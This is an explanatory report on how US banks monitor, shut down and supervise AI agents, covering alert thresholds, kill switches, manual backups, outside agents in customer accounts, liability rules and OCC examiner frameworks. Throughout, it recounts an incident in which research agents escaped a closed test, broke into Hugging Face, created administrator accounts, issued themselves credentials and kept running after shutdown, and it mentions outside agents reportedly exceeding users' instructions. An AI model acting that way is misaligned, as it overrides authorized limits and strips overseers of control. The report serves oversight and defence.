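Requiring stronger evidence removes 90% of the false alarms, but the bank then misses two harmful actions a day instead of about one every ten days. Checking only the riskiest actions, such as payments, changes to permissions and transfers of data out of the bank, looks much better. However, the calculation assumes that all ten harmful actions are among those 50,000, which may not be true if, for example, an agent reads files it shouldn't.

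The share of true alarms is low mostly because harmful actions are rare, not because the software is poor. If 1,000 of the million actions were harmful, the original software would catch 990 of them and raise about as many false alarms, so roughly half its alerts would be true. A bank whose agents behave well will therefore have a lower ratio of true alarms to false ones than a bank whose agents behave badly, so that ratio alone is not a sound basis for judging a monitoring system.

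### Would better monitoring have stopped the July attack?

Fortune pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers early on July 11, so if OpenAI is right, its staff would have known by early July 10 at the latest. That could have been soon enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, though it might still have been too late for the Modal customer whose application the agents broke into on July 9.

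The finding is plausible because so many agents were exchanging messages so openly. But OpenAI reached it with hindsight, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction would be. For its review of past activity, OpenAI used what the investigation had uncovered to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. A monitor adjusted this way should do well on the July records, but it is unknown how well it would do on a different kind of attack.

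OpenAI also hasn't said how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same week. That number matters because a monitor that flagged every agent would also have caught the attack. A bank could run a stronger test on its own agents by locking the monitor's settings first, then having a separate team stage an incident without telling the people on duty, and counting the false alarms at the same time.

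A timely alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In the clearest case, staff let the hacking test continue after the June 27 alert. Even a security team that responded to an alert the next morning could have missed nearly all of the 13 hours the agents took to gain administrator access at Hugging Face.

### The 30-minute rule

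OpenAI's new rule deals with this kind of delay. When its monitors detect the most severe kinds of activity, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it.

This rule could have made a difference on July 19. According to OpenAI, its security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to start reading the 956 secrets. If the alert had counted as severe and reached staff at once, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, about two hours before the agents started reading the secrets.

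For some bank work, 30 minutes is far too long. Meghji's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated an old program in August 2012. The program made millions of mistaken trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. If the losses were spread evenly, the firm would have lost about $290 million before a pause at 30 minutes. An agent that trades or makes payments therefore needs limits that stop it automatically. OpenAI also aims to eventually make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

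A 30-minute pause is reasonable for the loan agent. If the agent handles 400 files in an eight-hour day, the pause delays 25 of them, and most of those customers would never know. The bank can therefore pause it on fairly weak evidence. But the bank can't apply the rule to every alert. With 1,010 alerts a day, staff would receive a new one about every 86 seconds, and agents would spend much of the day paused. For the rule to work, the bank must decide in advance which few kinds of alert are severe.

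### What a kill switch has to do

A kill switch for an agent disconnects it from other systems, revokes its credentials, and finds any processes it started so that staff can stop them too. The banks in the Reuters story were reviewing whether their kill switches could disconnect an agent and identify the processes it had started.

The bank can easily disconnect the loan agent by stopping the wrapper. The model then can't do anything more, because nothing runs its tool requests. But if the agent had scheduled an email to the bakery for 5 p.m., the email system would still send it. A credential that the agent had copied somewhere else would also still work. Even withdrawing the credential may not be enough, because some systems leave a user signed in after the password stops working.

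OpenAI's clean-up shows how much a more capable agent can leave behind. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 sections of the package service that agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running on a different model had found key material left by earlier agents and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to replace the key, because agents with the key could issue new credentials even after the old ones were canceled.

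It is also hard to be sure that every copy has stopped. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down. They later found another version with little traffic, which they shut down on July 29. Banks may have similar trouble. Duffus and May (2026) wrote in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that many banks can't produce a current list of where they use AI.

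Meghji noted that taking an agent offline halfway through a batch of payments, without a fallback, is an incident in itself. He recommends slowing the agent down first, then restricting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and shutting it off only if those steps fail. This makes sense for an agent that is making too many mistakes, but the bank should immediately disconnect one that is copying customer data to an outside address. Staff should also save the agent's records and files before wiping anything, as OpenAI did with the package service's storage on July 5.

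Someone also needs the authority to take an agent offline. Duffus and May want each high-risk system to have a named person who can do this, clear conditions for doing so, and someone responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. They argue that committees tend to stall when speed matters most. One person will sometimes be unavailable, so in practice the bank needs a rota. It should also decide who can approve a restart, since OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 before the people in charge understood what had happened.

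Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control". Testing in production interrupts real work, but a test on made-up files wouldn't reveal whether another department's software depends on the agent. A bank could start by stopping the agent for one team on a quiet afternoon.

### The 72% figure

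Nobody seems to know how many US banks have a kill switch for their AI. American Banker's June headline put the share of banks lacking "AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting" at 72%. The figure comes from the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), for which Wolters Kluwer asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" rather than whether the institution had a kill switch.

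Respondents could choose from four answers. Of the 230 respondents, 79 (34%) chose kill-switch protocols and 87 (38%) chose reporting AI failures to regulators, which together make up the 72%. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

The share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%, and the survey doesn't show which. Bankers had to name a weakest area, so some might have picked the kill switch even though their employer had a good one. Others whose employer had none might have picked reporting because they thought it was in even worse shape.

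Wolters Kluwer (2026) added to the confusion in its May press release by describing the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which they hadn't been asked. Duffus and May, who both work for the company, were more careful in August, writing that about 72% had named "one or the other" as the area where they felt least prepared.

The survey also sampled individual banking professionals rather than banks, so several could have worked for the same bank. Their employers ranged from community banks to institutions with more than $50 billion in assets. They answered questions about AI models in general in April, three months before the incident. The survey is decent evidence that many bankers saw stopping a model and reporting its failure as weak points. It doesn't show that most banks lacked a kill switch, or that reviewing one this fall was new work for them. Supervisors were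 already asking about kill switches in June, so some banks had probably looked at theirs by then.

### Doing the work without the agent

A bank that can't manage without an agent will be reluctant to stop it. Duffus and May argue that the kill switch then exists only on paper. One of Reuters' sources said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

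For loans, the obvious backup is for staff to do the work by hand. Suppose the loan agent handles 400 files a day and staff can handle 60. If the bank shuts the agent off for three days, the backlog grows by 340 files a day, or 1,020 in total.

| Day without the agent | New files | Files staff finish | Files waiting at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 60 | 340 |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 680 |
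| 3 | 400 | 60 | 1,020 |

The backlog will still be there when the agent returns, because at 400 files a day the agent only keeps up with new applications. If staff continue to finish 60 old files a day, they will need 17 more working days to clear the remaining 1,020. Letting the agent handle 500 files a day would cut that to about a week, but the bank would be raising the agent's workload just after an incident, when it has the least reason to trust the agent.

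Staff can reduce the harm by choosing the 60 most urgent files. A family due to buy a house on Friday should come before a business that wants to replace a van next spring. The bank might also bring the agent back with fewer powers. If the agent had emailed the wrong customers, for example, it could still read applications and do the arithmetic while staff sent the emails.

A bank has to approve or refuse a card payment within seconds, so employees couldn't take over fraud detection by hand if the agent were stopped. The realistic backup is older software with fixed rules, such as blocking large purchases from a country where the customer has never spent money. These rules will block more legitimate payments than the agent does and probably miss some newer kinds of fraud. The bank has to keep them up to date even while the agent is working well, when it may be tempted to drop them to save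 money.

Financial-crime reviews fall in between. Staff look into transactions that might involve money laundering or other crimes. A review can usually wait a day or two, but not indefinitely, because US banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity once they detect it. These reviews also require more experience than checking whether a tax return is missing, so the bank can't simply borrow people from another department.

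A second agent could take over in any of these cases, but it has to run on a different model if the first agent's model was at fault. Before July, when Wolters Kluwer asked bankers which structural weakness posed the greatest risk to their AI operations, 21% chose reliance on similar models and another 21% chose the lack of an exit strategy.

Incident investigators may also need a backup AI model, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to process its attack data. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that, before an incident, organizations choose and check a model they can run on their own computers.

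Manual work is probably the backup that declines fastest. Employees who haven't checked a loan file in a year will be slow at it, and some of those who were good at it will have left. The bank can measure the decline by switching the agent off for a day. If staff finish only 40 files that day instead of 60, a three-day shutdown would leave 1,080 files waiting, and clearing them at that pace would take 27 working days instead of 17.

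## Outside agents in customer accounts

A bank can shut off its own loan agent, but not an agent that a customer has signed up for elsewhere. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, books travel and gives advice based on a user's bank balances. By late October, several of the largest US banks were blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts.

### What banks did in October

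Jamie Dimon told analysts on JPMorgan's October 13 earnings call that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). The bank would not let such agents move money or pay bills, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that finance chief Jeremy Barnum said JPMorgan blocks some services that use customers' passwords to let agents move money. The bank was also working on a safer way to give agents access.

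The block is narrower than a ban on all outside agents. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank supports customer-authorized data sharing through other companies. Muse reads balances through one such company, Plaid, so that feature may well still work for JPMorgan customers. Meta would not comment on how further blocks would affect Muse.

Other banks took similar steps (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*; Dunya News, 2026, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*). The Dunya News article appears to reprint a Reuters story.

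| Company | Reported step | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Blocks agents that log in with customers' passwords | Executives and a spokesperson |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access until it has rules on who is liable for their payments | The bank, in a CNBC interview |
| Citi | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions, but allows some read-only access | The bank |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | Its chief executive |
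| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | Working to contain the risks from agents | Unnamed sources |

On October 22, Mills reported in Axios that banks had found outside agents at work in customer accounts. Some agents had contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. EconoTimes wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and that Axios had not said every bank it named had confirmed an incident. On October 23, two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, and a third said customers had been sharing passwords with agents. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

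The claim that agents exceeded their instructions therefore depends on Axios' unnamed sources, who may not have been able to tell. Mills also reported that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. Call center staff may be alarmed when an agent phones to dispute an overdraft fee, but the customer may have told it to get the money back. Banks might also miss an agent that did exceed its instructions.

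The problem may also have been small so far. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said he gets a daily count of blocked agents and "it's not many". He thinks this is because people aren't yet using agents for their finances, but his count covers only the agents Schwab catches. Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026) that in many cases customers just give agents their passwords, which violates their bank's terms.

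### Passwords and data connections

When a customer gives an agent her password, the agent signs in to the bank's website as her and can do nearly everything she can, such as read statements, add payees and send money. Unless the bank can tell the two apart, it can't stop the agent from sending money without also stopping her.

Spotting an outside agent in a customer's account is difficult because banks designed their fraud controls for people. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), a commentary in Digital Transactions, calls this the biggest technical challenge in spotting fraud by agents. A bank can look for the same kinds of clues it uses for an agent on an employee's login, but an agent running in the customer's browser uses her computer and internet connection. Stricter checks would also lock out some customers who use ordinary software to fill in forms.

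With an authorized data connection, the agent never receives the customer's password. The app sends her to the bank's own login page, where she signs in and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, usually to an intermediary such as Plaid, and the token allows its holder to read those accounts but not to move money. The bank can cancel the token without making the customer change her password, and its records show which company requested the data.

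The bank can limit a token more precisely than a customer's login, because it issues the token for one purpose, while the login has to allow everything the customer might want to do. An employee's login creates the same problem when an in-house agent uses it. Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) warns that banks without secure data connections may have limited visibility of customers' agents. Akoya sells these connections, but its point follows from how tokens and logins work.

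A read-only agent can't pay a bill, however, and the bank has little control over the data once another company holds it. Some financial companies allow agents more than read-only access but less than full control. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to place trades. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. Robinhood, an American brokerage, offers agents separate accounts with their own funds, spending limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer still bears the risk, but someone who puts $500 in such an account should lose no more than that if the agent can't borrow or add money.

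Meta and Sierra, which makes AI for customer service, are developing a standard way for a personal agent to identify itself and get its owner's permission. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design Meta's official route into accounts. A standard like this would help with honest agents, but banks would still have to detect those that pretend to be the customer.

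### Security and self-interest

Banks cite fraud, unsettled liability and the difficulty of telling an agent from its owner. An agent using a customer's password looks much like a thief using it, so a bank that routinely let automated sessions through would make theft easier. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent or the agent had got in by itself.

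There is little evidence that customers' agents have caused harm. American Banker noted that American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but most of these agents did not exist then. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about three agents that allegedly breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. Criminals ran those agents, so the case shows little about the risk from an assistant that a customer has chosen.

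The case against the blocks is that the money belongs to the customer, and people already let accountants, relatives and budgeting software help with their finances. An agent could be especially useful to someone who finds bank websites hard to use. Federal law partly supports this argument. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to make account information available to customers in electronic form, though a lawsuit immediately challenged the 2024 rule meant to implement it. The section does not give customers a right to have software move their money.

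Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, but an agent could move spare cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, according to Albu's description of a report by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo. A customer with $20,000 in checking would earn $20 a year at the average rate and $800 at 4%. Few people move their money each month, but an agent could do it automatically.

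JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Apollo's economist calculated that paying 3% on this money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. This is an extreme case because it assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, including money customers need for next week's bills. Paying it on a much smaller share of the deposits would still be expensive.

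Blocking competitors' agents may also benefit banks by giving their own AI assistants an advantage. Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna* that several of the largest banks are building such assistants while tightening their terms for outside ones.

These motives are hard to separate, because a bank worried about security and a bank worried about losing deposits would both block password sharing. The difference should become clearer once agents have a safe way to move money. A bank concerned only with security would then let a customer's agent send her savings to a competitor as easily as it pays her electricity bill. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds. The approval step is sensible protection against mistakes, although it would also slow the movement of deposits to other banks.

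Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, whose article draws on the *Financial Times*. This suggests officials take the risks seriously. They might also welcome the blocks as a way to protect the cheap deposits that banks use to fund loans.

### Who bears the loss

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, set the main US rules on unwanted electronic transfers from personal accounts. If a thief uses a stolen password, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft generally loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, she can also lose whatever the thief takes from then on.

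These limits apply only to unauthorized transfers. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use the account. Under the official commentary, this rule holds even when the person exceeds the customer's instructions. If a mother gives her son her card and PIN to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, she is responsible for the full $500.

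Banks can argue that an agent with a shared password is in the same position as the son. A banking industry source quoted by Dunya News said such transactions can't count as unauthorized, and JPMorgan's executives warned customers that they could be liable. But the rule concerns access a customer gives to another person, and software is not legally a person. A court might decide that she gave access to the company running the agent, or that she used a tool to make the payment herself. She would probably bear the loss either way. Still, lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

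The customer has a stronger case if a hacker steals her password from the agent's company, because she never gave it to the hacker. She also has a stronger case if she allowed an agent only to read her account but it moved money.

An updated Wells Fargo agreement covering roughly 70 million digital customers took effect on November 24, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). The bank treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", as Faisal (2026) reported in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Citi's new terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, which also names PNC and Citizens among the banks that changed their terms.

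A bank can't use a contract to remove the protections in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a customer shared her password and the agent made a mistake, the new terms may mostly restate her existing legal position. Citi's hacking clause looks more open to challenge, since the act may well protect the customer in that case. The terms could still discourage customers who read them from complaining.

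The terms also weaken banks' incentive to make the blocks work, because the customer bears the loss if a bank fails to spot an agent and the agent sends money to the wrong place.

By December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks were treating customers unfairly in this way, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) identified California as one of them. The scrutiny makes the terms a less certain defense, although an inquiry is not a finding that any bank broke the law. Banks have faced a similar problem with Zelle, the instant payment service. Digital Transactions describes years of disputes over who was responsible when scammers exploited it.

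### How in-house agents differ

A bank's in-house agents raise some of the same worries, but the bank has much more control over them. It also has a harder time shifting responsibility for their mistakes to customers.

| Question | In-house agent | Outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | The bank, usually on a model from an AI company | Another company or the customer |
| Who can see its activity? | The bank can record the instructions, tool requests and results | The bank sees logins and transactions, while the agent's operator may see the rest |
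| Who grants its access? | The bank | The customer, by sharing a password, or the customer and bank together, through a data connection |
| Who pays for its errors? | Usually the bank, at least at first | Often the customer if she shared her password, though the law is unsettled |

A bank can remove a single permission from its own loan agent, but not from an outside agent that logs in with a customer's password. This helps explain why banks mostly block outside agents but put limits on their own, as they did in the November measures.

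Suppose a customer wants to pay a $240 electricity bill from Lakeside Power, an invented company. She asks an outside agent to do it and gives the agent her bank password. The agent mistakenly adds a different company, Lakeside Power Tools, as a payee and sends the money there. At JPMorgan, the payment should fail if the bank recognizes the agent. If it doesn't, the bank's records will look as if the customer herself logged in, added the payee and paid the $240.

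She finds out when Lakeside Power sends a late notice. She tells the bank that she named the right company, but the bank has no record of what she told the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a similar problem with shopping agents: a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The agent's company may have a copy of her request. Even if the copy proves her right, she will probably have to seek the money from Lakeside Power Tools or the agent's company, because she gave the agent her password. She should change her password and tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission, which would strengthen her position if the agent made another payment.

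With a read-only connection, the agent could not have sent the payment. It might still have given her the wrong company's details, but she would have had a chance to notice before paying.

Now suppose she enters the correct company in the bank's own bill-payment service, and an in-house agent matches her bill to the wrong payee. The bank can compare her instruction with what the agent did. Regulation E treats an incorrect transfer as an error, so if she reports it in time, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Once the bank confirms the error, it has one business day to correct it. It can then try to recover the $240 from Lakeside Power Tools, but she doesn't have to wait for it to succeed. A business customer such as the bakery would not have these protections and would depend instead on other law and its contract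 with the bank.

The bank can also search for other customers with the same problem. If its own agent mistakenly sent 300 payments of $240 to Lakeside Power Tools, the total would be $72,000, and the bank would have good reason to take the agent offline that afternoon. If an outside agent made the same 300 mistakes for customers of 50 banks, each bank would see about six ordinary-looking payments, and the agent's company might be the only one that could see the pattern.

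## What US supervisors expect

Federal supervisors oversee banks' AI agents through general banking law, nonbinding guidance, and questions from their examiners, who inspect a bank's records and interview its staff. Supervisors have not issued binding rules specifically for these agents.

### Model risk management

Banks have used statistical models for decades to approve loans, set prices and spot fraud. A bank can lose money if a model is wrong or if staff use it for something it wasn't built to do. Model risk management is the practice of testing, documenting and monitoring models to reduce that risk.

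Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 small businesses, and its model gives each a 2% chance of default. The bank expects about 20 defaults. If 50 businesses default and the bank loses $40,000 on each, it has lost $1.2 million more than it planned for.

Validation is meant to catch such a problem early. Someone who did not build the model checks whether its design makes sense and whether the data behind it represent the bank's borrowers, then compares its predictions with what happened. The bank keeps monitoring the model after that, because a model built on data from good years may do badly in a recession.

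The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out these practices in joint guidance in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. For 15 years it was the main federal text on how a bank should manage its models.

### The April guidance and its omission

The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The bulletin announcing the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving".

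If the bank uses a statistical model to estimate the bakery's chance of defaulting on the loan, the guidance covers that model. It doesn't cover the division that produced the ratio of 1.25, which is simple arithmetic. It also doesn't cover the agent that fetches the estimate, does the division and writes the note. A bank could therefore follow the guidance exactly without ever testing the agent, which decides what to do with the estimate.

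The omission frees banks from less than it seems to, because the guidance isn't binding even where it applies. The OCC (2026) stated in its news release that failing to comply would not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The omission does give a bank good grounds to object if an examiner tries to apply this particular guidance to its agents.

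A bank's other obligations don't change when it uses an AI agent. A lender may not discriminate by race, whether a clerk or an agent reads the application, and a bank that skips a sanctions check has broken the law even if its software made the mistake. Supervisors can also act against any unsafe or unsound banking practice. In June, Stanley (2026) wrote in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators considered definitive guidance impractical because the technology was moving so fast, but that banks still had to address the risks.

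Some bankers would have preferred more help from regulators. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many concerns about agents themselves. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, is calmer in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, where it describes many core principles of model risk management as a good starting point for generative and agentic AI.

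Testing before release, monitoring during use and planning for failure all suit the loan agent. Comparing predictions with results is harder. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but the agent can handle a missing tax return in several acceptable ways, so the bank has to define a mistake before it can measure how often the agent makes one.

The agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects comments but imposes no requirements. In May, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, took the OCC's twice-yearly risk report as a sign that guidance was coming. The OCC warned in that report that AI was making attacks on banks faster, more sophisticated, and easier for less skilled criminals to carry out.

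### What examiners asked in June

By June, examiners were already asking banks how they controlled AI, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Three unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map where they used AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. One said AI came up in every examination. The OCC did not respond to Reuters, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

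The examiners worried mainly that AI might exceed its authorized access, but they also asked whether a tool could infer data it wasn't allowed to see. Banks will find inference harder to prevent. An agent with no access to a customer's medical history might still work out from her card payments that she is having cancer treatment. Access controls wouldn't stop this, because the agent is allowed to read those payments.

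All three sources said supervisors asked who had the authority to intervene and whether the bank had a kill switch. Supervisors also asked whether AI suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's security standards. One source said they asked whether the bank had an exit strategy if a supplier's system suffered a safety breach. That question became much less hypothetical when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in less than six weeks later.

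The sources said supervisors were gathering information and were not restricting particular uses. But a bank that has struggled to answer a question about kill switches will expect the same question at its next examination, so it has a good reason to build a kill switch before then.

They also said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. This is odd, since the agencies had excluded agents from their model guidance two months earlier. The sources may have meant conventional AI models, or examiners may have been informally applying the old principles to agents.

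### The legal standing of the OCC's framework

On November 4, the OCC issued a more detailed guide for federal examiners, a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. Its title, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading to anyone who knows the term from AI research, where it usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An executive order this fall made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for all AI. The OCC defines it as whatever the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes even an ordinary fraud filter. The framework is mostly about generative and agentic systems, however, because the April guidance covers the rest.

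The OCC describes its framework as a resource for examiners that creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and it does not expect banks to assess themselves by it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should fit their work to the size and complexity of the bank and to the importance of each use of AI. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a loan agent makes bad recommendations, for example, the bank manages the resulting risk as credit risk.

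PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd, an attorney at the firm Polsinelli, urged banks to review their controls, supplier contracts and incident plans, particularly where agents can change account records or carry out transactions. Banks can start by writing down what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. The advice is sensible because any bank that has seen the likely questions will prepare answers, whatever the OCC says about expectations.

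The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The OCC supervises only banks with federal charters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small, alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state agencies' umbrella group had published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Two mid-sized banks with nearly identical agents could face different questions because one has a state charter and the other a federal one.

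### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six headings, which it calls pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
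| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
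| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, so the table has eighteen entries for sixteen components.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the components. Under the first, a bank may write down what an agent is and isn't for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. For the loan agent, this might be a one-page document that includes whether the agent may search the archive for a missing tax return. The bank would still need software to enforce that rule.

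A bank may classify the risk of an AI use by considering how serious and how reversible a wrong decision would be, how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data are, how well anyone can explain its output, and how wide its permissions are. The bank may repeat the assessment after any material change. Giving the loan agent an email tool would be a material change even if the model and its instructions stayed the same.

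The control pillar is the broadest. Data governance also covers data that the system itself creates, such as logs and outputs. The compliance component is based on the view that AI does not change a bank's legal duties, but that its speed and opacity can make a breach harder to detect or explain. For example, a US lender generally has to tell a refused applicant the main reasons, so an agent that recommends refusals without usable reasons causes a legal problem even when its recommendations are good.

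Examiners reviewing cybersecurity may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, the points where an attacker could get in. On that view, even a tool the loan agent never uses adds to the bank's risk, because an attacker who hijacks the agent could use it.

The model risk component brings back, in adapted form, much of what the April guidance left out. Some model risk management principles may help with agents, with adjustments for systems that can respond differently to the same input and for suppliers that keep updating their models. The OCC gave its examiners this advice less than seven months after excluding agents from its model guidance.

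To oversee its AI systems, a bank may keep a complete inventory of them and name an owner for each use. It may monitor average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, which matters for agents because a good average can hide a single disastrous action. The board may also set a risk appetite for AI, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, but the OCC doesn't require a separate one.

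For more consequential uses, the resilience pillar includes documenting and testing how the bank would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and keep operating. The pillar also covers outside agents that contact the bank through the bank's own channels, such as the ones banks began blocking in October.

The OCC classified supplier risk as a matter of assurance rather than control. This makes sense because a bank can't control how an AI company trains a model and can only ask for evidence that the model is safe enough to use.

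### Consequences matter more than sophistication

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The framework is not a rule, and the OCC wrote "could" rather than "must". A more consequential use may warrant less autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent checking and stronger backup arrangements.

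For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose the simple agent starts 20,000 payments a day, averaging $5,000, and sends one in 100,000 to the wrong place. It will make a mistake about every five days, costing an average of $1,000 a day if the bank recovers nothing. Suppose the drafting model produces 1,000 drafts a day and makes a mistake in one of every 50. That is 20 mistakes a day, but if an employee spots and corrects each in three minutes, correcting them takes an hour. The drafting model does much less harm even though its error rate is 2,000 times higher.

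The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, sample definitions of the tiers, and a glossary. Banks don't have to adopt the tiers. A use's tier may depend on its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", or how much deciding and acting the bank hands over to the system. The table applies those factors to the OCC's two examples and to the loan agent, which is not in the framework.

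| System | Consequence of a mistake | Transfer of agency | Human oversight | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agent that starts payments | Money may leave the bank for good | High | Possibly none before payment | Highest |
| Loan agent that reads folders and saves notes | A loan officer may rely on a wrong note | Moderate | An officer makes the decision | Middle |
| Advanced model that drafts internal documents | An employee corrects a poor draft | Low | An employee reads every draft | Lowest |

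The loan agent would move to a higher category if the bank let it refuse applications without an officer's involvement, even though its model had not changed. A bank that classified its systems by technical sophistication would miss this change.

Sophistication does matter, however, when a model's access isn't limited to its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working in a closed environment, and their potential consequences looked small until they found a way out. The OCC's comparison assumes that the drafting model can only draft. A bank has to check this, because a capable model with someone else's login and a tool for running code could do much more. Permission scope is one of the framework's risk factors, so an examiner who asks what the system can access, as well as what it is for, should catch the problem.

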